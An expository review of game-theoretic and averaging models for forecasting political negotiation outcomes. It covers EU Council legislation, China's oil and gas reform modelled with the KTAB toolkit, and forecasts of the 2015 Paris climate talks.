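In the exchange model, the Commission cares most about the link to targets and France cares most about scrapping, so each gives way on the issue it cares less about. The Commission moves from 90 to 73 on scrapping, and France moves to 100 on the targets. Similar trades with other governments follow, which bring the first forecast closer to the outcome and move the second further away.

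The challenge model did badly on scrapping, even though the weighted median of the opening positions, 0, was exactly right. Its risk formulas made the Commission, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Austria aggressive because they were far from the expected outcome. Within a few rounds, no simulated government still supported the existing rule, which survived in the real talks.

### The results

Arregui Moreno gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, for each model on the 100-point scales.

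| Model | All issues | Two options | Ranked options | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 23.5 | 38.1 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| Exchange model | 25.2 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Challenge model | 28.8 | 39.6 | 27.0 | 24.5 |

The weighted mean beat the challenge model by more than chance would easily explain. Its lead over the exchange model was too small to be conclusive, and the two were tested on slightly different sets of issues. The exchange model covered 137 issues and the others 154, because trading requires at least two issues in a proposal.

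Averaging has a weakness that the overall figures don't show. When an issue has only two possible outcomes, 0 and 100, the average almost always falls between them and so cannot be exactly right. The exchange model did much better on such issues. It also improved as positions became more polarised, while the other two models got worse. Arregui Moreno had expected polarisation to favour the challenge model, because coercion should matter most in sharp conflicts.

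*Evaluating political decision-making models*, Achen's chapter in the project's 2006 book *The European Union Decides*, compared all the competing models. According to Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén's summary, bargaining models were more accurate than procedural ones, and mixed models did worse the more procedure they contained. The weighted mean was the most accurate, while the challenge model was only slightly better than the procedural models. In a 1994 comparison on sixteen issues, the challenge model had been the most accurate, though not by a statistically significant margin. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attribute that earlier result to luck in a small sample.

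The winning model was not very accurate either. Its errors in Achen's comparison were typically between 17 and 27 points, depending on the procedure, and Golub stresses that the plain mean did just as well, even though it ignores capability and salience and gives Luxembourg as much weight as Germany. The contest is therefore good evidence that outcomes tend to fall near the middle of the opening positions, but poor evidence for the idea behind the weighted mean, that strong and attentive actors pull the outcome towards themselves.

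Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested that idea in 2010 with different versions of the Nash solution on the same 66 proposals. One version weighted governments by salience, and another by capability. A third gave an advantage to governments that answer to a powerful parliamentary committee at home, following Schelling's argument that constraints can strengthen a negotiator. The salience version was the most accurate. Including capability increased the average error, but models that did so gave relatively precise point predictions, which suggests they had both more exact hits and more bad misses. Constraints at home made little difference.

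Golub objects that they filled gaps in the data with estimated positions and left the weighted mean out of the comparison. Their results are therefore better evidence of which ingredients help a Nash model than of which model is best overall.

### Why averaging did so well

Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén think that averaging resembles how the Union works. Governments prefer unanimous decisions even when a qualified majority would be enough. Coalitions also change from one issue to the next, and a single left-to-right ordering of the actors would account for only about a third of the variation in their positions. A government that outvotes another today may need its help next month, so it can make sense to concede something to everyone, especially to those who care most, and expect the same treatment later. The weighted mean approximates the Nash solution when everyone finds failure to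 agree very unattractive, which fits this account.

They illustrate the norm with a story from December 2004, when Cyprus was resisting a deal on membership talks with Turkey. The French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told the Cypriot president, "This is not the way we do business in the EU", and Cyprus gave way. The story also shows how hard it is to separate norms from coercion, because even a public-spirited appeal carries some pressure when it comes from the president of France.

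The exchange model may have predicted outcomes less accurately than averaging because trades hurt bystanders. Arregui Moreno added up the simulated gains and losses within each of 49 proposals. On average, the traders gained 0.11 units of utility, while other actors gained 0.70 and lost 1.28. Governments that want broad agreement would discourage such deals. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Across all the proposals, the model's errors were larger where bystanders lost more, but the relationship was only just significant at the 10 percent level, and it disappeared among proposals with exactly two issues.

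The mean's accuracy could also have a statistical explanation, which would hold even if negotiators never compromised. A forecast near the middle of a scale cannot miss by much more than half the scale's length, whereas a forecast at one end can miss by the full length. Averaging also cancels some of the experts' errors, because placing one government too high may offset placing another too low.

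In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita replied to the first results by questioning whether the measurements suited all the theories equally. His challenge model needs the positions that actors defend in the talks, which already allow for what they think they can get, but the experts had reported the outcomes that actors liked best. This could have put his model at a disadvantage, though measuring the effect would require a second set of positions. He later tested the Predictioneer's Game on European data as well.

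The models also differ in too many ways for a ranking to show which kind of influence matters. The exchange model calculates expected outcomes with a mean and the challenge model with a median, so a difference in their errors might have nothing to do with trading or coercion. Achterkamp (1999), in *Influence strategies in collective decision making*, therefore rebuilt both models so that they differed only in how actors influence one another. The baseline was the weighted mean of the opening positions, which is what remains when the influence stage is removed.

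Achterkamp tested the three models on four collections of real decisions, including Dutch wage agreements and European social policy. The baseline, an average, did remarkably well, but the best version of the more elaborate exchange model beat it. The rebuilt challenge model did worse than the baseline. Achterkamp suspected that trading works best when the same people settle several questions at once and expect to meet again, which describes wage talks well.

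### Working backwards from outcomes to capability

Perhaps the weighted mean is the right model and the capability scores are wrong. In many statistical studies, governments with more votes did no better, and sometimes worse, at getting outcomes close to their own positions. Golub therefore reversed the usual procedure and looked for the capability scores that would have made the weighted mean most accurate.

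Golub estimates that a supercomputer would need nearly 100,000 years to try every combination of scores for 17 actors with 41 possible scores each. He therefore used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 sets of scores, calculates the average error of each, and discards the worst. It then combines parts of the better sets into new ones and makes a few random changes. After many generations, the sets become nearly identical and stop improving. Golub ran the search separately for each procedure, first allowing any score from 0 to 100 and then only scores within the range that the experts had given.

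| Procedure | Issues | Error with voting index | Error within experts' ranges | Lowest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Codecision, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Codecision, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

Across all 162 issues, the average error falls from 22.9 to 19.9 when the scores stay within the experts' ranges, and to 16.7 when they have no limits. But Golub measured these errors on the same outcomes he used to find the scores. In the last row, he fits 17 scores to 12 issues, so almost any set of outcomes would have produced a large improvement. He did not test the scores on other laws, although the later data would make that possible.

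The scores are hard to believe. In the unrestricted search, Sweden, Ireland and Finland dominate codecision by qualified majority, while France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom all score zero. Under consultation by qualified majority, the Parliament scores 70, more than any government, even though the Council may legally ignore it. Germany has some influence under one procedure and hardly any under most of the others. Golub tried to explain the pattern by how extreme each government's positions were, how often it took a position, and whether it was chairing the Council, but none of these factors accounted for it.

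Luck, in Barry's sense, probably explains much of it. If Ireland happened to start close to the final outcome on many of the 56 issues, the search would give Ireland a high score. An analyst who wants to estimate capability from outcomes should at least fit the scores on one set of decisions and test them on another.

Even with capability scores chosen by the search to fit the outcomes, the weighted mean has an error of about 20 points on issues decided by qualified majority. Unless the algorithm missed a much better solution, no fixed set of scores can bring the error far below that. Most of the error must then come from other sources, such as mistaken positions or saliences, capability that changes from issue to issue, or the averaging rule itself. Golub also acknowledges that the model or the data may be at fault.

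### Could measurement error have chosen the winner?

In 2007, Junge and Koenig urged researchers who test procedural models to specify actors' preferences more accurately. Slapin went further and argued that errors in the data could make the wrong model perform best in such tests.

Slapin simulated a world in which a procedural model was true by construction. Two actors, the Council and either the Commission or the Parliament, bargained over 150 issues with the status quo at 0. The Council's position was a random number between 0 and 60, and the other actor's was a random number between 40 and 100. The second actor always made the best proposal for itself that the Council would accept. Slapin then added random errors to every position and outcome to mimic mistakes in expert reports, and used a regression to see whether the procedural model or the Nash solution explained the results better.

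| Typical size of error, in points | Simulations in which the true model won |
|---|---|
| 2 | All |
| 4 | 77 percent |
| 8 | Under 2 percent |

The procedural forecast loses more accuracy because it magnifies errors in the experts' estimates. In the earlier example, it is twice as far from the status quo as the government is, so an expert who puts the government at 38 instead of 30 raises the forecast by 16 points, from 60 to 76. The same error raises the Nash forecast by only 9 points, from 38 to 47. Slapin thinks an error of about 8 points is the least one should expect in an expert's estimate.

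Leinaweaver and Thomson replied in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*. They accept that measurement error is important but argue that Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences are distributed among the Union's decision-makers. They simulated data that matched the known distributions more closely, again assuming that the procedural model was true. This time the procedural model gave the most accurate forecasts, even with large errors in the data. They conclude that the original contest would have shown it if the Union worked as the procedural model describes.

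Slapin shows that modest errors in the data can reverse a ranking, so performing best on noisy data does not prove that a model describes the process. He does not show that such a reversal happened in the published comparison. His simulation has two actors instead of seventeen, and it compares regression coefficients, whereas the published ranking rests mainly on average errors. The reply is the better guide to the actual data because its simulations resemble them more closely. Its results make it unlikely that random error alone put the procedural models at the bottom, but they give less reason for confidence in the order of models with similar scores, such as the weighted mean, the plain mean and the exchange model.

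Slapin also argues that measurement error can make the Parliament look weaker than it is. Researchers usually calculate the Council's position by averaging many governments' positions, which cancels some of the errors, but they have only one estimate for the Parliament. In a simulation where the two had equal influence, a regression rated the Council as stronger 92 percent of the time. Anyone who infers capability from outcomes should allow for this, because the actor whose position is measured more accurately will look more powerful.

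When Slapin corrected for the problem in the later European data, the estimated influence of the Commission and the Parliament roughly doubled. An increase is believable, but not one of this size, because he set the standard deviation of the error at about that of the recorded positions. Taken literally, that would mean that the recorded differences in these two bodies' positions from issue to issue were entirely error. He reports similar results with other settings.

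### When failure costs more than the status quo

Besides making random errors, a researcher can mismeasure a negotiation by being consistently wrong about what happens if the talks fail. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, studied 35 disputes over the Union's rules on government deficits and debt between 1997 and 2013. Formally, the existing rule stayed in force if talks failed, but the governments feared much worse. A failure in 1997 would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and a failure during the debt crisis could have delayed rescue loans and broken up the currency area.

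They therefore tested two versions of the procedural model. One used the legal status quo. The other assumed that failure to agree was so bad that nobody would reject a proposal merely because the existing rule was better. In that version, the Commission could get its favourite among the outcomes that the necessary majority could not agree to improve on.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
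| Weighted mean | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, costly failure | 20.0 |
| Plain mean | 20.3 |
| Mean weighted by salience only | 20.7 |
| Procedural model, legal status quo | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, legal status quo | 47.9 |

Changing the assumption about failure reduced the procedural model's error by more than a third. The revised model was closer to the outcome than the weighted mean was on 18 issues, further away on 11, and tied on six. Its average error was still higher because its misses were larger. The mean is therefore the better choice for avoiding large errors, though the procedural model may be a reasonable choice for users who need the exact terms of a deal.

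These results suggest that earlier procedural models did badly partly because researchers had assigned the wrong value to a failure to agree. A single disputed clause may have an obvious legal status quo, but governments vote on a whole law, and rejecting it can be far worse for them than keeping the old clause. The Nash solution that used the legal status quo had the largest error, probably for the same reason.

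The evidence covers only thirty-five issues in one policy area. Franchino and Mariotto deliberately chose negotiations in which failure would have serious consequences, so the revised model might do worse on ordinary laws. When they added random errors to the positions, it fell from second to fifth among the seven models they tested.

In a later experiment like Slapin's, each model was treated in turn as true and some positions were miscoded. The weighted mean had an average error of 3.3 points when it was the true model, while the procedural model had an average error of 10.3 when it was true. On these data, imperfect coding would therefore make a correct procedural model look worse than a correct weighted mean. This supports Slapin's mechanism, even though his original simulation was unrealistic.

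### Predicting who moves

Achterkamp points out that a correct forecast does not show that the actors behaved as the model assumes. Suppose three equally weighted actors start at 0, 50 and 100, and the talks end at 50. The outer two may have persuaded each other to meet in the middle, or one of them may have forced the middle actor over to its side before a later trade undid the effect.

A stricter test compares each actor's predicted and actual movement. The researcher records each actor's position when the talks opened and again later, then checks whether the model correctly predicted which actors moved and in which direction. This test is particularly demanding for simulations, because predictions of movement are what they add to a simple formula. In the fishing case, the challenge model predicted that all the supporters of the existing scrapping rule would abandon it, but they did not.

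Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union and shifts in actors' policy positions*, applied this test to the 28 proposals for which the project had information on movements. Actors changed position often, which suggests that the important bargaining happens before the vote, as all these models assume. Arregui and colleagues concluded that compromise and exchange explained the shifts better than coercion, which had also done worst of the three on outcomes.

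The test does not settle whether compromise or exchange is the better account, and the 28 proposals are fewer than half of the original sample. The records of movement also come from people's accounts of the talks. One informant, speaking about a law on chocolate, said that "at the start of the negotiations, the positions tend to be more extreme", and that the parties converge once they learn what is feasible. If governments open with exaggerated demands, some of the recorded movement is only governments dropping demands they never expected to win, and a simulation would be wrong to explain it as persuasion, a trade or a surrender.

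## China's state-owned energy companies: an open model that gives probabilities

Every model in the European Union comparison forecast a single point, such as 40, without showing whether another, such as 0, was almost as likely. The KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB), a free package for building bargaining models, can calculate a probability for every option. Researchers at KAPSARC, the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Riyadh, used it in *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) to forecast whether China would give private companies a larger role in producing oil and gas.

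### Two questions about reform

China's leaders had promised market reforms in 2013, and an anti-corruption campaign was removing executives from the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), the largest state company in the sector. Many observers expected major changes. In the third quarter of 2014, KAPSARC interviewed specialists from the industry in China and from think tanks abroad. The team combined the specialists' estimates into one set of scores without adding its own opinions. The interviews showed that the subject needed two issue scales.

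| Private companies' access | Reform of CNPC |
|---|---|
| 0: extreme limits | 0: no change |
| 15: only in joint ventures with state companies | 10: symbolic changes, such as less patronage |
| 30: by exception, with government approval | 30: open tendering for service contracts |
| 70: limited access without government approval | 60: forced sale of major assets, such as pipelines |
| 100: policy open to private companies | 100: CNPC broken into smaller companies |

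On the first scale, policy at the time stood near 15, or nearer 30 for unconventional energy sources.

The actors included Communist Party leaders, ministries, state companies, a conservative "old guard" within CNPC, foreign oil companies and the US government. On the access question, the specialists gave President Xi Jinping a capability of 100 but a salience of only 0.3, for an effective power of 30. Premier Li Keqiang had a capability of 65 and a salience of 0.65, so his effective power was higher, at 42. The effective power of all actors totalled 400. Xi's position was 30, also the weighted median of the opening positions.

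### From a preference to a probability

When the actors compare two options, *x* and *y*, KTAB calculates how much weight each actor puts behind the one it prefers. Let *w* be the actor's effective power and *u* its utility, from 0 to 1. The package has three basic voting rules, and "voting" here covers any use of influence:

- **All-or-nothing:** the actor exerts all of *w* for the option it prefers, as the weighted median assumes.
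- **Proportional:** the actor exerts *w*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].
- **Cubic:** the actor exerts *w*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]³.

The proportional rule is for lobbying and other costly efforts, and the cubic rule is for actors who ignore small stakes and fight hard over large ones. Wise and colleagues give the example of a tax break that costs a million voters a dollar each and gives one company a million dollars. The two sides cancel out under the proportional rule, but the company easily wins under the cubic rule. KTAB also offers two mixtures of these rules. The China study used the proportional rule.

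Each coalition's strength is the total weight on its side. KTAB calculates the probability that *x* wins as its coalition's share of the two coalitions' combined strength, the same formula the expected utility model uses.

In *Toward the Integration of Policymaking Models and Economic Models*, Wise and Efird explain why they prefer a probability to a certain winner. A vote of 11 to 10 settles a question in a legislature, but a campaign that outspends its rival by 11 to 10 is only slightly more likely to win, with a 52 percent chance under the formula.

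With more than two options, KTAB uses these pairwise probabilities to model an endless series of contests. At any moment one option is in favour and a rival challenges it. The formula gives the probability that the rival replaces it. Each step depends only on which option is currently in favour, so this is a Markov process. An option's probability is the share of time it is in favour in the long run, which is the same whichever option started.

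This invented example has three actors and three options, at 0, 40 and 100. Utility falls with the square of distance, so small concessions reduce an actor's utility only slightly.

| Actor | Position | Effective power | Utility of 0 | Utility of 40 | Utility of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 55 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

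Under the all-or-nothing rule, option 0 beats option 40 by 55 to 45. Under the proportional rule, A has only 0.16 of utility at stake in that choice and exerts 55 × 0.16 = 8.8. B exerts 2.4 and C exerts 19.2, so option 40 wins with a probability of 21.6/30.4, or 0.71. Repeating this for the other pairs, and drawing each challenger at random from the other two options, gives these long-run probabilities:

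| Option | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 25% |
| 40 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |

The most likely outcome moves from 0 to 40. A has more than half of the effective power, but it would accept 40, and C badly wants to avoid 0.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. KTAB has a second formula that squares the strengths before comparing them, so a two-to-one advantage gives an 80 percent chance of winning instead of 67 percent. In the example, squaring raises the probability of option 0 under the all-or-nothing rule from 44 to 54 percent. Determining which formula comes closer to real frequencies would require a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

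### Ten turns of bargaining

In each turn of the China simulation, every actor picks a target and proposes a compromise based on the Nash bargaining solution, with conflict as the outcome if they reach no deal. An actor that receives several proposals can accept only one, which the program picks at random using probabilities from the pairwise method.

A third party that joins a conflict and backs the loser must adopt the winner's position, so it may do better to stay out. This risk makes the model more realistic than the expected utility model, in which third parties lose nothing by giving their support.

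On the access question, the actors began in three rough groups. Li's group was at 40 to 50, Xi's was around 30, and the third, at 0 to 15, included the CNPC old guard and the chairman of another state oil company. The US government started at 100 with an effective power of only 4 and moved to 20 in the first turn. The finance ministry and other moderate reformers gradually joined the more conservative majority. After ten turns, positions ranged from about 15 to 45, and the KAPSARC team concluded that private companies had little prospect of a larger role.

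The actors disagreed more about CNPC. Xi's group stayed at 20, while the reformers settled around 40 and 50. The team expected reform somewhere between 20 and 40. Many of the specialists who supplied the model's inputs had expected substantial reform of CNPC, contrary to this forecast.

The simulation added little to the access forecast, because the weighted median was already 30 before any bargaining. It mainly contributed a detailed account of who might join whom. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* reports the actors' final positions but not the probabilities of the outcomes, which would have shown how firm the forecast was.

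The team also tested whether a leader could force reform through by moving Xi's starting position on access from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and doing the same for Li. The centre of the group hardly moved, so they concluded that institutional inertia was stronger than any individual.

The scores largely guaranteed this result. Xi had 30 of the 400 units of effective power, so moving him from 30 to 100 raises the weighted mean of the opening positions by only about five points. The test changed his position but not his salience, although a leader who wanted to open a whole industry would probably care about it more. With a salience of 1, his share of the effective power would rise from 7.5 to 21 percent. The other actors also kept their starting positions, whereas officials in a one-party state may change theirs when the leader does. The team acknowledges that major reform would be more plausible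 if whole factions followed their leaders. The team reports only one run for each starting position, so chance may explain some of the differences between runs.

### What happened to the reform

The forecast for CNPC, a range of 20 to 40 on the scale, was too low. In March 2019 a party commission chaired by Xi approved a plan to separate the pipelines from the oil companies. The government founded a state company, PipeChina, that December, and in 2020 CNPC's listed subsidiary transferred its main pipelines to PipeChina for cash and shares. This outcome closely matches point 60 on the scale.

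The result for access is less clear. From May 2020, private and foreign-funded companies registered in China could apply for rights to explore for and produce oil and gas if they had net assets of at least 300 million yuan, and they no longer needed a state partner. These rules went further than the forecast, but state companies still dominate production. The forecast therefore looks more accurate when judged by who produces the oil than by what the rules allow.

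The team forecast only the "near term", and their data were five years old when PipeChina was founded. But they concluded that reform would fail even with Xi's support, and it went ahead with his support. Either his influence was scored too low, or other actors had changed their minds by 2019.

### Several issues at once

The team simulated access and CNPC separately, but KTAB can also combine issues. A position is then a list of numbers, one for each issue, such as (30, 20) for Xi. Wise and colleagues give each actor a separate salience for each issue. An actor's saliences add up to at most 1, and the remainder represents everything outside the model. Distance counts for more on issues the actor cares about, so two actors with the same position and capability may rank the same packages differently. Differences in salience also make trades possible, as when a vegetarian and a carnivore divide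 a meal of vegetables and meat.

However, majority choices can cycle when there are several issues. Suppose three equally powerful actors are dividing a budget of 100, and each actor's share is a separate issue.

| Proposal | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Actors 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, actors 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and actors 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every option loses to another, so a model that searches for an unbeatable option finds none.

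The Markov process still works, because it needs only the pairwise probabilities. In this example it gives each proposal a probability of one third, which correctly reflects how uncertain the outcome is. If the actors' effective powers are 45, 30 and 25 instead, the cycle remains, but the probabilities become 43 percent for X, 28 for Y and 29 for Z. Wise and Efird note that the distribution is usually flatter when there is a cycle than when there is a clear winner.

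Cycles cannot occur under the proportional rule. The margin of *x* over *y* is the sum of *w*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] over all actors, which equals

Σ *w* *u*(*x*) − Σ *w* *u*(*y*)

Each option therefore has a single total that does not depend on its opponent, and the option with the highest total beats all the others. This holds for any number of issues and even for options that have no order. Wise and colleagues call the winner the central position. On one issue scale, it is the weighted median if utility falls with distance and the weighted mean if utility falls with the square of distance, as in the approximate Nash solution.

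The central position always exists, but it can be unstable. Wise and Efird describe six actors in two camps, with 112 units of influence on the left and 111 on the right. If the actors barely mind small concessions, the central position is a compromise at 54 on a 100-point scale. If they strongly dislike even small concessions, it is at one camp or the other, and a slight change in the data can move it from 25 to 84. Under the cubic rule, generally no option is unbeatable, even when the options lie on a single line.

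### Taking utilities from an economic model

In the China study, an actor's utility depends on how far an outcome is from its position. This measure does not work well for taxes, because two very different tax plans may leave an industry with the same income. Wise and Efird therefore replace distance with the income each actor expects.

Their demonstration uses an invented economy that depends on exports. The actors are five industries and groups that represent labour and capital. Each proposes a list of taxes and subsidies on exports, and the taxes must pay for the subsidies. The program then calculates the effects in order:

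1. A tax or subsidy changes the price of each export, and foreign demand responds. If demand varies with the inverse square of the price, for example, a 10 percent subsidy raises it by 23 percent.
2. An input-output model calculates how much each industry must produce to meet that demand, including the goods that industries buy from one another.
3. The model divides the resulting income among the industries and among the owners of labour and capital. Each actor's expected share determines its utility.

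The actors need not agree about these effects. In the demonstration, the industries account for the investment needed to support growth, while labour and capital ignore it, so they expect different results from the same tax plan. Allowing for such disagreement is sensible because negotiators act on what they believe about the economy, even when they are wrong.

The actors then look for better proposals. Each one multiplies its utility from every current proposal by that proposal's probability and adds up the results. An actor would gain more from an enormous subsidy for its own industry, but nobody else would support it, so the actor may propose a smaller one if the extra support makes up for the loss.

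With this approach, experts don't have to score positions and salience on the economic questions, but someone still has to estimate each actor's capability. An error in an actor's economic model will affect the real actor's bargaining only if that actor makes the same error, so the modeller has to know how ministries and lobby groups make their own forecasts. The demonstration shows that the two kinds of model can work together, but it does not test their accuracy because the data are invented.

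### What open code changes

The code for the expected utility model and Senturion was private. Brian Efird, who helped write the report on Senturion, later worked on KTAB, which KAPSARC released under the MIT licence. This allows anyone to copy, change or sell the code. The China study also lists its scores for every actor, so a critic can rerun the model with a higher salience for Xi or a different voting rule and see how the results change.

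Wise and colleagues count 600 possible versions of the step in which actors choose whom to pressure, and the other steps have options too. Readers can see from open code which version an analyst chose, but not which version is right. An analyst could also try many versions and publish only the most convenient one. The China study describes its choices but reports results for only one combination.

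KTAB also has no track record of its own. Wise and colleagues cite successful tests on wars, votes in the US Congress and thousands of policy questions, but those tests used other models of the same general type. Experts in the field told them that the claimed success rate of over 90 percent came from carefully choosing suitable problems and rejecting the rest.

KAPSARC, which paid for the work, describes itself as independent and non-profit, though the Saudi state founded it. Its researchers have been KTAB's main users. Besides the China study, they produced two case studies of policy questions in the Arab Gulf, which they summarise in *Modeling Collective Decision Making Processes with the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis*. In 2016 they were still working on a graphical interface, and users had to compile the model before running it.

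KAPSARC still lists KTAB among its offerings, but that does not show that anyone maintains the code. A prospective user should check when the code last changed and whether it still compiles on a current computer, then try to reproduce the published China results before changing anything.

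## The Paris climate agreement: two simulations and 38 experts forecast the same talks

The China study used only one model, so nobody could compare its forecasts with another model's. Six researchers set up such a comparison before the United Nations climate conference in Paris. They asked experts what the conference would decide on 13 questions and ran two simulations, the exchange model and the Predictioneer's Game, on the same questions. They published forecasts from all three methods in October and November 2015. The conference opened on 30 November, and Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) scored the forecasts in *Predicting Paris*.

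Two of the six, Frans Stokman and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, had forecast the previous attempt at a global treaty, in Copenhagen in 2009. Pashley reports in *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* that Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement with a limited fund for adaptation. His exchange model identified two issues that would block anything better: whether the treaty would extend the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make emission cuts that others could verify. In October 2009, Bueno de Mesquita wrote that the summit would be a "bust". Both men correctly predicted that it would not produce a binding treaty, but Stokman's forecast was more informative because it named the obstacles.

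According to Scientific American's *Game Theory*, Bueno de Mesquita's model also showed support for tougher rules fading until hardly any political will remained at the end of the century. It is too early to score that forecast. The agreement in Paris six years later is evidence against a steady decline, though the United States' two withdrawals from it fit the forecast.

### Thirteen issues and sixteen actors

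The team chose the issues using the draft negotiating text of February 2015, the parties' submissions, and conversations with negotiators and scholars. The issues concerned emissions cuts, money, or adaptation to a changed climate, and each had a scale from 0 to 100. On the question of who should pay for climate measures in poorer countries, for example, 0 meant only developed countries had to contribute, 20 meant other countries were invited to contribute voluntarily, 60 meant some of those other countries had to contribute, and 100 meant all countries had to.

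The 16 actors were seven large countries, the European Union and eight groups, such as the small island states and the Arab countries. Treating a group as one actor hides its internal disputes, and some members of the team would have preferred to model the factions separately. *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations* (Stokman and Thomson, 2015) does not list France, which chaired the conference, as a separate actor because the European Union already represented it and a second entry would have exaggerated Europe's influence.

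The team identified the actors' positions by reading 185 documents that the parties had submitted since 2011 and by interviewing negotiators. They judged salience partly by how often and how strongly an actor had stated its view. They also scored each actor's flexibility, an input that only the Predictioneer's Game uses.

Sprinz and colleagues had two sets of capability scores, one from negotiators and one from members of the research team. The two sets agreed closely, and they report the same main findings with either. The negotiators gave China and the United States 100, the European Union 75, Brazil 70 and the African states 25. Many of the officials who helped worked for the European Commission or European governments, so a panel from elsewhere might have scored the actors differently.

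Stokman and Thomson also recorded how much each actor wanted an agreement of any kind. The small island states scored 100, Russia 10 and the Arab states 5. The exchange model does not use these numbers, so it may understate the influence of Russia and the Arab states, which could easily accept failure.

### How the exchange model finds a trade

The exchange model first calculates the weighted mean of the actors' positions on each issue, which is the outcome they expect if nobody trades. Two actors can trade across two issues if they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both and differ in how much they care about one issue relative to the other. Each then gives way on the issue that matters less to it.

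In the first round, the program found 129 possible trades among 15 actors (Indonesia was left out for lack of data). In one, the United States would give way to China on who pays, and China would give way on differentiation, meaning how far the treaty should distinguish between the duties of developed and developing countries. The following invented example has the same structure but uses three actors of equal capability.

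| Actor | Differentiation: position | Differentiation: salience | Who pays: position | Who pays: salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.4 |
| B | 80 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 50 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.8 |

The expected outcomes are 38 on differentiation and 36 on who pays. A and B are on opposite sides of both. Suppose an actor's loss on an issue is the issue's salience to that actor times the distance between the actor's position and the expected outcome.

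If B moves from 80 to 20 on differentiation, the expected outcome falls by 12 points, to 26. That is worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 to A and costs B only 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. In return, A moves down by *n* points on who pays, which lowers the expected outcome there by 0.2*n*. The net gains are:

A: 7.2 − 0.4 × 0.2*n* = 7.2 − 0.08*n*

B: 0.8 × 0.2*n* − 2.4 = 0.16*n* − 2.4

The model sets the terms so that both partners gain the same amount. Here that happens when *n* is 40. A moves from 60 to 20, the expected outcome on who pays falls from 36 to 28, and each partner gains 4.

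C takes no part in the trade but loses 2.4 on differentiation and 6.4 on who pays. Its total loss of 8.8 is larger than the 8 points A and B gain together. A bystander with different positions could have gained from the same trade without conceding anything. Dijkstra and colleagues argue that these side effects can make a general compromise easier or harder to reach, depending on whether trades help or hurt third parties.

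The equal-gain rule requires comparing one actor's satisfaction with another's, which many economists consider meaningless. Sprinz and colleagues defend it with experiments in which bargainers tended to choose equal payoffs. The rule also makes it easier to agree on trades, because both partners rank a given trade equally highly. Under other rules, each actor may prefer a partner who prefers someone else, and nobody trades. An earlier version of the model (van Assen, Stokman and van Oosten 2003) used the Raiffa-Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each partner the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, A would then have to move 45 points instead of 40.

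The program carries out the most rewarding trades first. Deals are binding, and an actor may make later deals with others only if they do not harm its first partner. At the end of each round, the program recalculates the expected outcomes. Each actor starts the next round somewhere between its old position and its negotiated one, staying closer to the old position on issues it cares about. Stokman and Thomson ran ten rounds because positions rarely change much after that.

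Most actors in Stokman and Thomson's simulation roughly broke even, but China and Brazil lost substantially from other actors' deals. Stokman and Thomson therefore warned that both countries would need good reasons to accept an agreement. They also expected disagreement to persist on differentiation, who pays, and how to verify emission cuts.

The model's main forecast allowed trades across all 13 issues. An alternative forecast allowed trades only within three groups of related issues, because there were signs that negotiators would handle finance separately.

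### How the Predictioneer's Game works

The Predictioneer's Game keeps the threats and concessions of Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model but gives the actors more moves. It treats every issue separately, so the actors cannot concede on one issue in exchange for a concession on another.

Each ordered pair of actors plays a game in every round. With 16 actors, that makes 16 × 15 = 240 games. If A moves first, the game with B proceeds as follows:

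1. A decides whether to propose that B change its position. If A stays silent, B may make the first proposal instead.
2. B accepts the proposal or makes a counterproposal.
3. A then offers a compromise or tries to coerce B, which is costly for both.
4. If A offered a compromise, B can negotiate or try to coerce A.
5. An actor facing coercion gives in or retaliates.

Neither side knows whether its opponent is a "hawk", which would rather coerce than compromise, or a "dove", which would rather compromise. Nor does it know whether the opponent would retaliate under coercion or give in to avoid further losses. Every actor starts by assuming a 50 percent chance of each type.

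The actors then revise these beliefs with Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose that in some situation hawks coerce 80 percent of the time and doves 20 percent. If B coerces A, the probability that B is a hawk rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second act of coercion in the same situation would raise it to 0.94, and A would have more reason to offer B better terms. These percentages are invented; in the model, they depend on the actors' best strategies.

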